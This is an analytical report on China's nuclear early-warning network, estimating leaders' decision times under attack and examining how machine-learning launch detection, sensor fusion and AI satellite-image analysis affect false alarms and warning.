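The radars are easier to count because they are the size of buildings and do not move. China has been building them since 2009. Gorgoń reports that Logan and Saunders count at least seven at six sites. Cheng names five locations: Korla in Xinjiang, Pingliang in Gansu, Huanan County in Heilongjiang, Yiyuan County in Shandong, and Lin'an, a district of Hangzhou.

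China has expanded the network with a new radar at Yiyuan, on a mountaintop it was already using. The radar was built some time after November 2019 and appears in a commercial satellite image from February 2022. GBP's *A New Long-Range, Early-Warning Chinese Radar Revealed* (2022) says it probably covers all of Japan.

Chinese reporting puts the radars' range at around 4,000 kilometres, and Gorgoń compares them with the American PAVE PAWS warning radars. Assuming an intercontinental missile's warhead falls at about 7 kilometres a second, which fits the standard ballistics of a 10,000-kilometre flight, it would cover 4,000 kilometres in about nine and a half minutes. It moves more slowly near the top of its arc, so the true time is probably closer to eleven minutes. In either case, a radar near the target would first detect the warhead about two-thirds of the way through its flight.

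More powerful radars would not help much. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away, so an object 4,000 kilometres away must be about 1,150 kilometres up for a radar to detect it. An intercontinental missile peaks at around 1,300 kilometres. A radar near the silos already detects such a missile almost as soon as it comes over the horizon.

To detect an incoming missile earlier, China would have to put radars closer to the attacker. The United States has done this with radars in Greenland and the United Kingdom, which have a range of about 4,800 kilometres, according to the Institute of Chinese Studies (2020). A missile fired from North Dakota at the Yumen silos would arrive from almost due north, over the Arctic, Siberia and Mongolia. All three Chinese silo fields are within about 300 kilometres of the Mongolian border, so China has little territory to the north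 of them where it could build radars. The notice for Zhao's seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security lists geography among the obstacles to a Chinese launch-under-attack policy, and this lack of territory could be one reason.

A fixed array typically covers about a third of the horizon, so the seven radars could not all see the same missile. It is not publicly clear how many face north.

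Russia could help with this problem. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system, but he gave few details. The Department of War says more generally that Russia supplies China with technology and expertise for ballistic missile defence. Live data from Russia's own radars might help most, since missiles from the United States would pass over Russia several minutes before China's radars could detect them. But each government would have to trust the other with some of its most sensitive information, and the department thinks mutual distrust probably prevents such cooperation.

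### From rocket exhaust to launch order

The Department of War says that China's satellites can "reportedly" detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The word "reportedly" suggests that the department is repeating a claim rather than giving its own measurement. *Satellite images show China is building launch pads near nuclear missile silos* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Herald, omits the word and adds that the warning would give China "sufficient time" to fire its silo missiles before they are hit.

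A former Chinese officer made much the same claim years ago in a paper that The Japan Times (2020) reported on. He wrote that China could detect an attack and strike back within minutes, before the missiles landed. China had very few early-warning satellites at the time, so he may have been describing a goal rather than an existing capability.

The reported speeds are believable because a satellite that detects a large missile after 90 seconds still has at least another 90 seconds to follow it before the engines burn out. But the figures apply to a system that is working well and to a single missile or a clear attack. They do not show how long Chinese officers would spend on an ambiguous signal.

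After the alert, the leaders have to decide whether to launch and send the order. Saunders quotes the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, who says the order would probably go from the Central Military Commission to a joint command centre in the Western Hills outside Beijing, then to Rocket Force headquarters, then to the missile bases and the units below them. The military's automated command system should make this quick, but every headquarters that has to check the order adds time.

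The formula for decision time now needs one more term, for confirmation:

*decision time = flight time − (detection and reporting + confirmation + order transmission + missile launch)*

Confirmation here means any extra wait, after the satellite alert, for radar to report the same attack. The formula needs these values:

- **Flight time:** Thirty minutes for a missile from the United States is an assumed round number. Fifteen minutes for a submarine missile is a calculation. It assumes a submarine in the Philippine Sea about 2,900 kilometres from the Yulin field, the nearest of the three, and a missile that follows the path needing the least energy. Hami, the farthest field, would take about 18 minutes to reach.
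- **Detection and reporting:** Four minutes is the slower end of the reported range for intercontinental missiles. That a submarine missile would take the same time is an assumption.
- **Order transmission and missile launch:** Two minutes and five minutes are assumptions. Together they match RAND's 1975 estimate for Minuteman missiles.
- **Confirmation:** For a missile from the United States, the radar first sees the warheads nine and a half minutes before impact and is assumed to need one minute to establish a track. For the submarine missile, the extra wait is assumed to be one minute.

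| Minutes | From the US, satellites only | From the US, radar confirms | From a submarine, satellites only | From a submarine, radar confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detection and reporting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra wait for radar | 0 | 17.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Order transmission | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Missile launch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decision time** | **19** | **1.5** | **4** | **3** |

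The first column supports the claim that China would have enough time. Nineteen minutes is a short time to decide whether to fight a nuclear war, but it is enough to hold a conference call and ask whether there are other signs of an attack.

The second column is much worse. It is close to Hans Kristensen's estimate, quoted by Cheng, that early warning counterstrike would "only allow for a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact". If the radar detects the warheads eleven minutes before impact, the leaders get three minutes instead of one and a half. During the long wait for radar, they could meet as soon as the satellite alert came in and agree on what to do if the radar confirmed it. But they would lack time to think again once they knew the attack was real, or to resolve any mismatch between the radar and satellite data.

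That gives Beijing a strong reason to act on satellite data alone, or to combine the sensors without waiting. Richter and Tom conclude from Chinese technical writing that China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. The timeline shows how much time China would lose under such a rule, but it does not prove their conclusion.

### Why a submarine attack is different

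Waiting for radar confirmation adds much less delay when the missile comes from a submarine. A missile launched from the Philippine Sea would rise above the horizon of the radar near Hangzhou after about three minutes. If that radar faces the right way, it could detect the missile at about the time the satellite alert reached the command centre. China could require confirmation from both sensors and lose perhaps a minute, but it has only four minutes to begin with.

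Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference. If the order takes four minutes to get through instead of two, the leaders have two minutes to decide if they rely on satellites alone, and one if they wait for radar. If the missile follows a flatter path, it arrives sooner and there may be no decision time at all. A flatter path would probably reduce accuracy, which is a drawback when the targets are hardened silos. Aiming at Hami instead of Yulin gives the defender another three minutes, but an attacker could time its launches so that the warheads reached all the fields together, and the defender's warning time would still begin with the first launch.

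Chinese planners have good reason to worry about this case in particular, because the CSIS model of a disarming first strike on China uses warheads from American submarine missiles. The attack most often cited as a reason for China to launch early could therefore leave it only a few minutes to do so.

Beijing is also closer to the Philippine Sea than the silos are. A missile fired at the capital from the same submarine would land in about 13 minutes, so decision-makers might have to spend some of their four minutes getting to safety. Chambers and colleagues, writing about the American system, call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat to decision time.

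The Rocket Force seems to be trying to shorten its own reaction time. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist whom Gorgoń cites, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes". Gorgoń also describes a reported case in which a brigade that had just finished its preparations received warning of an incoming strike, then fired its missile and scattered its equipment with a minute to spare. Richter and Tom write that a research director in the Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This last example is the most worrying because some delays in a nuclear command system exist to prevent mistaken launches.

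### What one or two minutes of faster software would buy

Machine learning could shorten the reporting step. Asia Times describes a Chinese proposal for a "distributed early-warning detection big-data platform" that would combine data from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground radars in real time. Its designers intend it for missile defence, but getting a picture of an incoming attack faster would also help with a counterstrike.

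Suppose that such software cut the time between launch and alert by one or two minutes, and that nothing else changed:

| Decision time in minutes | No saving | One minute saved | Two minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the US, satellites only | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| From the US, radar confirms | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From a submarine, satellites only | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| From a submarine, radar confirms | 3 | 3 | 3 |

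The time saved matters most in a submarine attack, if leaders are prepared to act on satellite data alone. Two extra minutes would then increase their decision time by half. For a missile launched from the United States, two minutes would be a modest addition to the 19 they already have. If leaders wait for radar confirmation, a faster satellite report would alert them earlier but give them no more time after that confirmation, because the warheads would not come over the horizon any sooner.

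Software could also shorten the radar's part of the process, but only the minute or so it takes to turn the first echoes into a track.

Faster reporting could probably save about two minutes at most. If detection takes 90 seconds and the alert arrives after three to four minutes, the gap is only one and a half to two and a half minutes. Some of that is presumably spent on human checks, which China may want to keep. The Chinese analysts who expect AI to give leaders more time are right in principle, but the gain from faster reporting is small, and it is largest where leaders rely on a single kind of sensor. This estimate does not cover how often the software would be wrong in that situation.

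AI might save more time in other parts of the sequence, for example by preparing response options while leaders are still being connected. That would leave the formula unchanged but help leaders use the minutes better. Chambers and colleagues recommend similar improvements for American presidents, including clearer displays and briefings in less technical language, though few of these need AI.

### Few satellites and few spares

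Gorgoń writes that three satellites can support only a rudimentary network, and that losing one could blind it. He adds that Chinese analysts themselves argue they need more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

On this timeline, losing one satellite could take away more than 17 minutes from the leaders. Suppose that only the Pacific satellite can see the American silo fields, and that it fails or is disabled in an attack. The first sign of incoming missiles would then be the radar detection about nine and a half minutes before impact. After a minute to establish a track and seven minutes to send the order and launch, the leaders would have one and a half minutes left. They would have the same time if the satellite worked and they waited for radar, but without the satellite they would have no earlier alert and no second kind of sensor to check against.

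Warning of a submarine attack would be less affected, because another satellite should still be able to see the western Pacific. The network is therefore most fragile against missiles launched from the United States, for which it otherwise gives the most warning time.

This weakness may already be much smaller if the two satellites added in 2024 and 2025 are in the right places, but the Department of War doesn't give their positions. The department expects large constellations of small low-orbit satellites to support early warning, among other tasks. With enough of them, several would always be overhead, and losing one would hardly matter. But the Chinese constellations the department describes are mainly for communications, and they would need suitable infrared sensors before they could replace the Huoyan satellites.

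The radars have no easy substitutes either. If each covers a different direction, losing one leaves a gap that neighbouring radars can only partly cover. A country that required both satellite and radar confirmation would then have to decide whether to relax that rule for attacks coming through the gap.

### Weapons the network would mostly miss

All of this concerns ballistic missiles, which climb into space on a large rocket and come down on a predictable path. Cruise missiles and bombers do neither, and their heat may be too faint for the satellites to detect.

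Cruise missiles and bombers can also stay below the horizon of the long-range radars, where the radars' 4,000-kilometre range does not help detect them. A cruise missile flying 50 metres above flat ground is hidden from a ground-level radar until it is about 30 kilometres away. Even a radar on a 1,000-metre mountain could not detect it beyond about 160 kilometres. A bomber at 12,000 metres comes over the horizon of a ground-level radar at about 450 kilometres, but a stealth bomber's shape and coating may prevent detection until it is closer.

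Imaging satellites are not much help in finding stealth aircraft. A Chinese writer cited by Richter and Tom acknowledged in a 2024 post on an aviation account at the news outlet The Paper that analysts can't keep up with the growing number of pictures to search. By the time anyone has looked at a picture, the aircraft may also have moved a few hundred kilometres.

China's other sensors for these threats include over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, and new radar aircraft. The Department of War thinks the over-the-horizon radars can probably pick up aircraft and shipping in the area that separates the first island chain, which runs roughly through Japan, from the second, which runs roughly through Guam. These systems are used mainly to find conventional forces, and anything they detected would be reported first to air defence crews, who could try to shoot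 it down.

That fits the Chinese research on detecting these weapons, which is about interception, even though the military's 2020 textbook includes cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in "strategic early warning". Using such warnings for a nuclear counterstrike would be hard to justify. A Chinese expert cited by Richter and Tom argued in the Global Times in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight has a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If China treated every cruise missile as grounds for a nuclear launch, it would risk answering a conventional raid with nuclear weapons.

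Slow weapons would be a poor way to destroy the whole silo force, because a bomber from Guam would need more than six hours to reach Yumen and would fly much of the route over defended Chinese territory. Slow weapons would be more useful for hitting a few targets early, such as a coastal warning radar or a command centre. If they hit a radar, losing its signal might be Beijing's first nuclear-related warning.

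## Machine learning in launch detection and the problem of false alarms

Faster software would give Chinese leaders the most extra time if they acted on infrared data alone, but then they would have no radar data to catch the software's mistakes. In published tests, machine-learning detectors find faint moving objects much better than older methods do, but their performance often drops in scenes unlike their training data, and nobody has tested one on a nuclear attack. A more serious problem may come later, when software merges infrared and radar data into a single score and officers can no longer tell whether the two sensors agreed.

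### From infrared frames to a launch report

An infrared satellite sends down a stream of images in which a missile may fill only a few pixels. Software has to find the missile, track it and identify it.

It starts by removing the background. Land, cloud and sunlit sea all show up in infrared, but neighbouring pixels of cloud or sea usually look alike, so the software can estimate what each pixel ought to look like and subtract that. The oldest methods compare a pixel with a small patch around it. A later family treats the frames as a sum:

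*frames = background + targets + noise*

The software then looks for the split in which a few repeating patterns account for the whole background and the targets take up very few pixels. Neither approach needs labelled examples. But cloud edges, like targets, don't fit the background well, so they often remain after the subtraction. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a thousand papers, lists cloud edges and sea-surface clutter among the natural causes of false detections.

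Next, the software marks any remaining spot that stands out enough from its surroundings. Specialists call a target small if it covers less than nine by nine pixels, and dim if its signal is less than about three times the surrounding clutter. An intercontinental missile seen from geostationary orbit is small but not dim. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) puts the signal from its plume at about 780,000 times the sensor's own noise, compared with about eight times for the airframe of an SR-71, a fast American spy plane.

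Those ratios do not account for clouds or sunlight, but they suggest that a sensor should easily detect a large missile once it is above the clouds. Distinguishing the missile from other bright sources is harder. Research on finding faint objects therefore addresses only part of the problem of nuclear early warning, although it is directly relevant to detecting smaller missiles and aircraft.

The software then links spots from one frame to the next. A rocket accelerates along a smooth curve, a forest fire stays where it is, and random flickers rarely line up like a single moving object. Richter and Tom describe a Chinese method of this kind that Liu Hongliang and two colleagues proposed in 2021. It predicts the area where an object should appear next and combines several scans of that area before declaring a detection.

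Each extra scan takes time. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that an attacking missile burns for three minutes. A detector with the ten-second scan of the older American satellites would scan it about 18 times in that period, and waiting for ten scans would take half the burn. The scan rate of China's satellites isn't public.

Finally, the software classifies the track, using its speed, heading and changing brightness to tell a space launch from a short-range or an intercontinental missile.

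### What learned detectors add

A neural network trained on frames with the targets marked can perform one or more of these steps. In the second part of their survey, Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that networks have overtaken both older families of methods.

*FeedbackSTS-Det* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists missile warning among the uses of this technology. The researchers, most of them at a university in Chengdu, tested their own network and many rivals on videos that combined real satellite images with simulated satellite motion.

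| Method | Targets found | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built method | 78% | 1.8 |
| Best earlier network | 91% | 6.0 |
| New network, comparing every second frame | 95% | 0.55 |
| New network, comparing every fourth frame | 96% | 3.1 |

The other hand-built methods found between 9% and 55% of the targets. Much of the new network's advantage seems to come from using several frames rather than from learning alone. Four of the seven rival networks that looked at one frame at a time found fewer than one target in ten. The new network can also use later frames to correct its reading of earlier ones, which should reduce false alarms but requires waiting for those frames.

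Even 0.55 false pixels per million is a lot for a warning satellite. If its pictures had ten million pixels, each frame would contain five or six false ones on average. Tracking would remove most of them, since they would rarely form a plausible path, but the false alarms that remained would be the ones that move most like missiles.

These results also come from networks trained and tested on the same collection of videos. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained 14 recent networks on one collection of single infrared pictures and tested them on others. On one unfamiliar collection, all 14 found fewer targets and raised more false alarms than on test pictures from the collection they were trained on. MSHNet's detection rate fell from 93% of targets to 77%, while its false alarms rose from about 12 pixels per million to 66. On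 an easier collection, made up mostly of sky scenes, the same networks found more targets than on their own collection.

A detector's published score depends about as much on the test images as on the detector itself. A Chinese warning centre would have to measure performance on images from its own satellites, in every season and at every angle of the sun, and outsiders will not see the results.

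### Training without an attack

Bouwmans and colleagues blame the field's slow progress partly on the lack of a single large, realistic dataset. For missile warning, some of this data exists but is secret. Governments with warning satellites have recorded years of test launches and space launches, and even weather satellites pick up large rockets. *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES “see”?*, from CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin, lists Falcon 9 and Ariane among the rockets that American weather satellites have detected. A large enough rocket often shows up in all 16 wavelength bands of the satellite's imager.

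Engineers can use such recordings to train a detector to recognize a single rocket, but they have to simulate an attack, in which perhaps hundreds of missiles would rise within minutes while the attacker tried to blind the satellites. A network trained on that simulation learns what its designers assume an attack would look like.

The lack of data from real attacks mainly makes it hard to estimate how often a detector would miss one. False alarms are easier to study because satellites record harmless flashes every day. But the false alarms that matter most for nuclear war are very rare, and a test on 100,000 frames cannot show that a detector makes a certain mistake only once in ten million frames.

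### What an American trial found

The best public figures from real warning satellites are American. Staff track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article for the US Space Force's procurement arm. There are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or roughly five real events a month. The people who check the alarms pass on almost none of the false ones.

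In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, machine learning cut the false ones by 80% without discarding a real event. The software assessed dozens of features of each track, including its speed and altitude. With an 80% reduction, staff would still have to handle about 240 false alarms for each real event. They would have much less work, but the final decision would be almost as hard.

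The software made no mistakes on real events in the trial, but it may not have been tested on many. If the trial had the same mix as the monthly traffic, it contained only about 83 real events, though the organisers may have added more to make the test harder. Software that discards 3.5% of real events would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 83 without a mistake. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, losing 3.5% of the tracks at random would hardly matter, but a single fault that made the software discard all of them would be very serious.

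John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company building the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. China's network will probably face the same problem as it improves. Stengel said the software labels doubtful tracks but still shows them to an operator, whereas the Space Force article refers to reducing the number of false events that operators see. An operator who sees a labelled track can overrule the software, but nobody will notice a wrong call in time if the track is hidden. The Space Force planned to put the software into service in 2025, but does not appear to have announced whether it did.

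### What Chinese researchers have published

Bouwmans and colleagues estimate that Chinese laboratories produce at least 70% of the papers on finding small infrared targets. The most active author, Wei An, works at the military's National University of Defense Technology. China clearly has the expertise to build a launch detector that uses machine learning.

A smaller group of papers deals specifically with warning satellites. In 2019 Li Wenjie and colleagues, several of them at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied the infrared radiation of objects in space that can trigger a false alarm, so that later software could recognise those objects. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the causes of false alarms and ways to suppress them, and said that the problem "seriously affects the operational effectiveness" of the wider warning system.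 The two papers share four authors, so they appear to come from one team. The 2020 review describes the satellites as part of an anti-missile system, which fits missile defence at least as well as a nuclear counterstrike.

Another line of work combines sensors. Richter and Tom cite two studies by military-affiliated authors, from 2017 and 2018, both co-written by Li Changxi and Lin Han. The researchers fed measurements of a missile from several sensors into a neural network, which produced a single identification. A 2021 paper by Xue Guibin and colleagues set out a design for a faster and more automated recognition system. The paper is only three pages long, so it is presumably an outline. Richter and Tom connect its authors to the missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang, where China also has a large warning radar.

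None of these papers proves that the Chinese military uses such software in a warning centre. Engineers publish many methods that are never used, and armed forces tend to keep secret the ones they adopt. The fusion papers may also be about a different task. In missile defence, "target recognition" usually means picking out a warhead from decoys and debris, which defenders do after they know a missile is coming.

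### How a fused score can hide a missing confirmation

Richter and Tom argue that Chinese military writers highly value reacting quickly, and that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* has very little on false alarms. They add that researchers who do discuss false alarms mostly propose technical fixes rather than rules that would slow a response, and that fusing sensor data is one of the favoured fixes. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably relies on better software to guard against false alarms, where the United States relies on its two-sensor rule.

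Early-warning systems can combine sensor data late or early. In late fusion, separate programs classify the infrared and radar data, and a person or another program compares the results. In early fusion, one network takes in the plume's brightness, the radar echo and the object's speed together and returns a single figure, such as "97% ballistic missile". An officer can't tell from that figure whether both sensors supported it or a very strong infrared signal outweighed a weak radar one. Engineers like early fusion because it often makes better use of faint data.

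Distance makes this worse for China. A missile from the United States would not come into range of China's radars until about 20 minutes into its flight. Until then, a fused score would be based on infrared data alone. If the display did not make that clear, officers might believe that both infrared and radar had confirmed the launch.

Fusion is still faster and copes better when a sensor fails, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that it can also reduce the effect of an error in any one sensor. A good fused system would lower its score if a radar detected nothing where a missile should be. These advantages probably outweigh the loss of a separate check in missile defence, where a mistake usually means a wasted interceptor, but they may not in nuclear retaliation.

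The weakest part of the argument is that it treats the absence of a strict two-sensor rule for nuclear launches from technical journals as evidence that China has no such rule. China's military would have little reason to describe the rule there even if it existed. Richter and Tom accept that no outsider can judge with high confidence whether it does. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese engineers are building tools that would make such a rule easy to abandon.

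### How much a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely an attack is after an alarm. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an attack is under way in any given period. It also assumes that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand periods without an attack.

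*chance that an alert is real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before the alert, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

In a billion periods, there would be a thousand attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise about a million false alarms. Only about one alert in a thousand would be real, even though the sensor is right 99.9% of the time when nothing is happening. American staff already work with a similar ratio of real to false alerts, although they count any missile launch as real, not just an attack.

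If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but only about a thousand of the million false alarms, so roughly half of the double alerts would be real. If half of each sensor's false alarms instead came from a cause that affected both, the second sensor would confirm about 500,000 false alarms, and only one double alert in 500 would be real.

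The same sum for a crisis uses a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack.

| What leaders have | Chance it is real on an ordinary day | Chance it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alert | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alerts, errors independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alerts, 1% of false alarms shared | 8% | 99% |
| Two alerts, half of false alarms shared | 0.2% | 66% |

On an ordinary day, the second sensor is valuable almost entirely because its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. If the two sensors share one false alarm in a hundred, the chance that a double alert is real falls from 50% to 8%.

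Software that reduces each sensor's false alarms can still make double alerts less reliable. Suppose that machine learning cut each sensor's false alarms by 80%, as in the American trial. If the sensors stayed independent, a double alert on an ordinary day would be real 96% of the time instead of 50%. But if the new software also caused the two sensors to share one in a hundred of their remaining false alarms, the figure would be about 32%, lower than before the upgrade.

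Software could introduce the same errors into different sensors' reports. Engineers might train the infrared and radar networks on the same simulated attacks, or an infrared alert might automatically lower the threshold at which the radar reports a track. Using two infrared satellites is a partial safeguard at best. They see a sun glint from different angles, so it may trigger a false detection from only one, but if both send their frames to the same network, its errors affect the results from both.

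In the crisis column, one satellite alert is as convincing as two independent alerts on an ordinary day. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the leaders' estimate of how likely an attack was before the alert. Nobody can measure that likelihood, and if the estimate is wrong, the result will be wrong too. A crisis may also bring more false alarms, for instance from missile tests or unusual military flights. If false alarms became ten times as common, the chance that one alert was real would fall from 50% to about 9%.

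The 66% figure is perhaps the most dangerous in the table, because leaders who believed they had two independent confirmations would be 99.9% certain, although one in three such alerts would be false.

### What a safeguard would look like

Richter and Tom say that signs China has kept a separate check would include separate infrared and radar assessments, more talk of false alarms among Chinese leaders, and the use of fused results only to advise officers, who would look at the individual sensors before reporting to the leadership. So far they see little sign of any of these in Chinese journals and public discussion.

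Separate assessments of the infrared and radar data would be the best evidence, because they preserve the information that a two-sensor rule needs. They would help less if the software for the two sensors shared training data, so research on how often both make the same mistake would also be worth finding. More talk among leaders about false alarms would be the weakest evidence, since a government can worry about them without doing much to prevent them.

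### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

According to Richter and Tom, a writer in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 in 2021 to argue against automating nuclear retaliation. The 1983 case is a useful test for a machine-learning detector because the misleading signal was in the infrared data itself.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his own account, he doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars never detected any missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds set off the alarm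 when the Sun, the satellite and an American missile field were unusually aligned.

A network trained on similar reflections would probably have rejected this one. Tracking might also have helped, since a reflection does not accelerate like a rocket. But the satellites were new and the alignment was rare, so their archive may have held no comparable example. A network trained without one could easily have classified a bright spot over a missile field as a launch, the closest match in its training data. The Early Warning Academy's work on the causes of false alarms is a sensible way to fill such gaps, at least for causes its researchers have thought of.

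Petrov's doubts about the size of the attack would have been harder to build into a detector. They came from his idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and engineers have no recorded examples of a nuclear war beginning to use as training data.

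## AI reading of satellite images for signs of attack preparations

Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles because it did not fit his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. Officers today could check such an idea against satellite images from the preceding hours and days, which might show bombers, submarines and support aircraft on the move. China has hundreds of imaging satellites and increasingly capable software for searching their images. These tools are good at revealing a large conventional build-up but would be much worse at revealing preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. It is not publicly known whether China uses them for nuclear warning.

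### How software turns pictures into a warning

The process starts with a list of places to watch, such as bomber bases, submarine ports and airfields used by tanker aircraft. Operators schedule satellites to image each one as often as possible, using radar at night or through cloud.

A detector then marks the aircraft, ships and launchers in each picture and, if the picture is detailed enough, identifies their type. An aircraft carrier more than 300 metres long is easy to find even if each pixel covers 10 metres. Telling a tanker from a radar plane of similar size requires much sharper pictures. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, analysts typically use images with a resolution of about 0.3 metres for bases and 3 to 10 metres for ships.

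The software compares the new count with earlier ones and raises an alert if it is far enough from normal. A simple test is:

*departure from normal = (today's count − average count) ÷ usual variation*

Suppose a port has an average of five missile submarines at its piers, with a standard deviation of one. If only two are there today, the count is three standard deviations below average, a result of −3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a result that low about one day in 740. But a system watching 200 such sites would raise such an alert by chance about every four days.

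Designers can eliminate most chance alerts by requiring several sites to look unusual at once. Military exercises can still cause false alerts, because bombers, tankers and ships are planned to move together.

### China's satellites and targeting software

China has more than 510 satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance or reconnaissance, according to Pentagon figures in SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). They carry optical, multispectral, radar and radio-frequency sensors. Chinese state media count more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites alone, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The two totals presumably differ in date or definition.

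The largest constellation, Jilin-1, has more than 150 satellites. Its operator, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, plans to have 300 and aims to photograph any place on Earth within 10 minutes. State media said in March 2026 that the company's satellites could already revisit a location up to 40 times a day, or every 36 minutes on average. Darkness and cloud would make many of those passes useless to an optical camera. The satellites would still have a good chance of spotting a submarine leaving the American base at Bangor, in Washington State, because it spends hours on the surface before reaching the open ocean. A bomber, however, could be 500 kilometres away before the next pass.

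Processing images on board a satellite can get results to analysts sooner. A satellite often has to wait for a ground station to come into view, and large images take a while to send. If an onboard computer finds the ships and aircraft first, the satellite can send a short list of their positions through a relay, but analysts may receive the list before they have a picture to check it against. In May 2025 China launched twelve satellites designed to run AI models in orbit, the first of a planned "Three-Body" computing constellation.

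On the ground, Chinese researchers are trying to automate more of the analyst's job. In spring 2026 Wang Lei and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the Air Target Agent System in the journal of the Chinese military's Space Engineering University. According to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*, a large language model divides a request, such as analysing a port, into smaller tasks. Software agents then detect and classify the ships, analyse the docks and predict traffic, running several of these tasks at once and sharing results. The system can also use information from drones, security cameras and people on the ground.

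Despite its name, the test that the researchers reported was on a port:

| Measure | Before | With the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the analysis | 342 seconds | 198 seconds |
| Tasks completed successfully | 70% | 90% |
| Use of the main processors | 34.2% | 67.8% |

Use of the graphics processors also rose by 148.4%. These are useful gains in efficiency, but none of the figures measures how many ships the system identified correctly. Saving 144 seconds also matters little when the next picture may be half an hour away. The main benefit is probably that the same computers could process about 1.7 times as many requests. Wang said larger, real-world deployments were still to come.

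In one experiment, a recognition model failed because other work was occupying the graphics processors, and the system switched to another model without human help. Automatic switching is convenient for a port survey but could cause problems in a warning system. If the replacement model recognises partly hidden aircraft that the first one missed, the count at a base will rise although nothing has moved. The software would need to record which model made each count and compare only counts made by the same model.

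### What MizarVision showed before the Iran war

The best public demonstration of AI-labelled imagery came from MizarVision, a Hangzhou company founded in 2021. It owns no satellites. It uses AI to search other companies' images and holds the certification required to supply the Chinese military, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Chinese government owns 5.5% of the company, according to Zwartz and Calderwood's *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (2026), a report for Australia's ABC News.

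The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. FlightGlobal and the ABC reporters described what MizarVision had posted on social media that week:

| Date of post | What it showed |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Patriot air-defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia |
| 26 February | Aircraft on the deck of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford; a second carrier apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman; fighters, tankers and transports on Diego Garcia |
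| 27 February | Eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda in Israel, four of them on the runway; dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan |
| 28 February | Patriot batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar; the flight path of a patrol aircraft that MizarVision suspected was protecting the second carrier |

One of the posts showed 16 tankers and six E-3 radar planes at Prince Sultan, according to Ynetnews' *Find the F-22*, while FlightGlobal described another with seven E-3s. The difference could mean that one plane had arrived or the software had missed one.

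The F-22 post appeared about 24 hours before the war began, but the age of the pictures is less clear. The House Select Committee on China (2026) searched a 48-hour window when it tried to work out who had taken one picture of Prince Sultan. A person in China's private defence industry told the Washington Post that MizarVision did not have real-time access to American imaging sources. A delay of a day or two between capture and public posting seems plausible, though paying customers may get the pictures sooner.

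That is fast enough to follow a build-up that takes weeks. But satellite images of fighters on a runway can't show whether anyone has ordered an attack for the next morning. MizarVision says on its website that it tracked the American escalation "months in advance" of the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Analysts told the Post that the raid still caught Beijing off guard. Both could be true, since a government can watch forces gather for months and still be surprised by the timing of an attack.

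The pictures may also have come from Western satellites. Hu Bo, a professor at Peking University who analyses satellite imagery, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that American and European satellites took them, judging by the pictures' resolution and the satellites' known orbits. The House committee agreed that the pictures were not Chinese and suspected that they came from Airbus. But its simulation showed only that Airbus satellites had been in a position to take one of them, and Airbus said the committee's letter contained "many inaccuracies". MizarVision says it uses both Western and Chinese suppliers.

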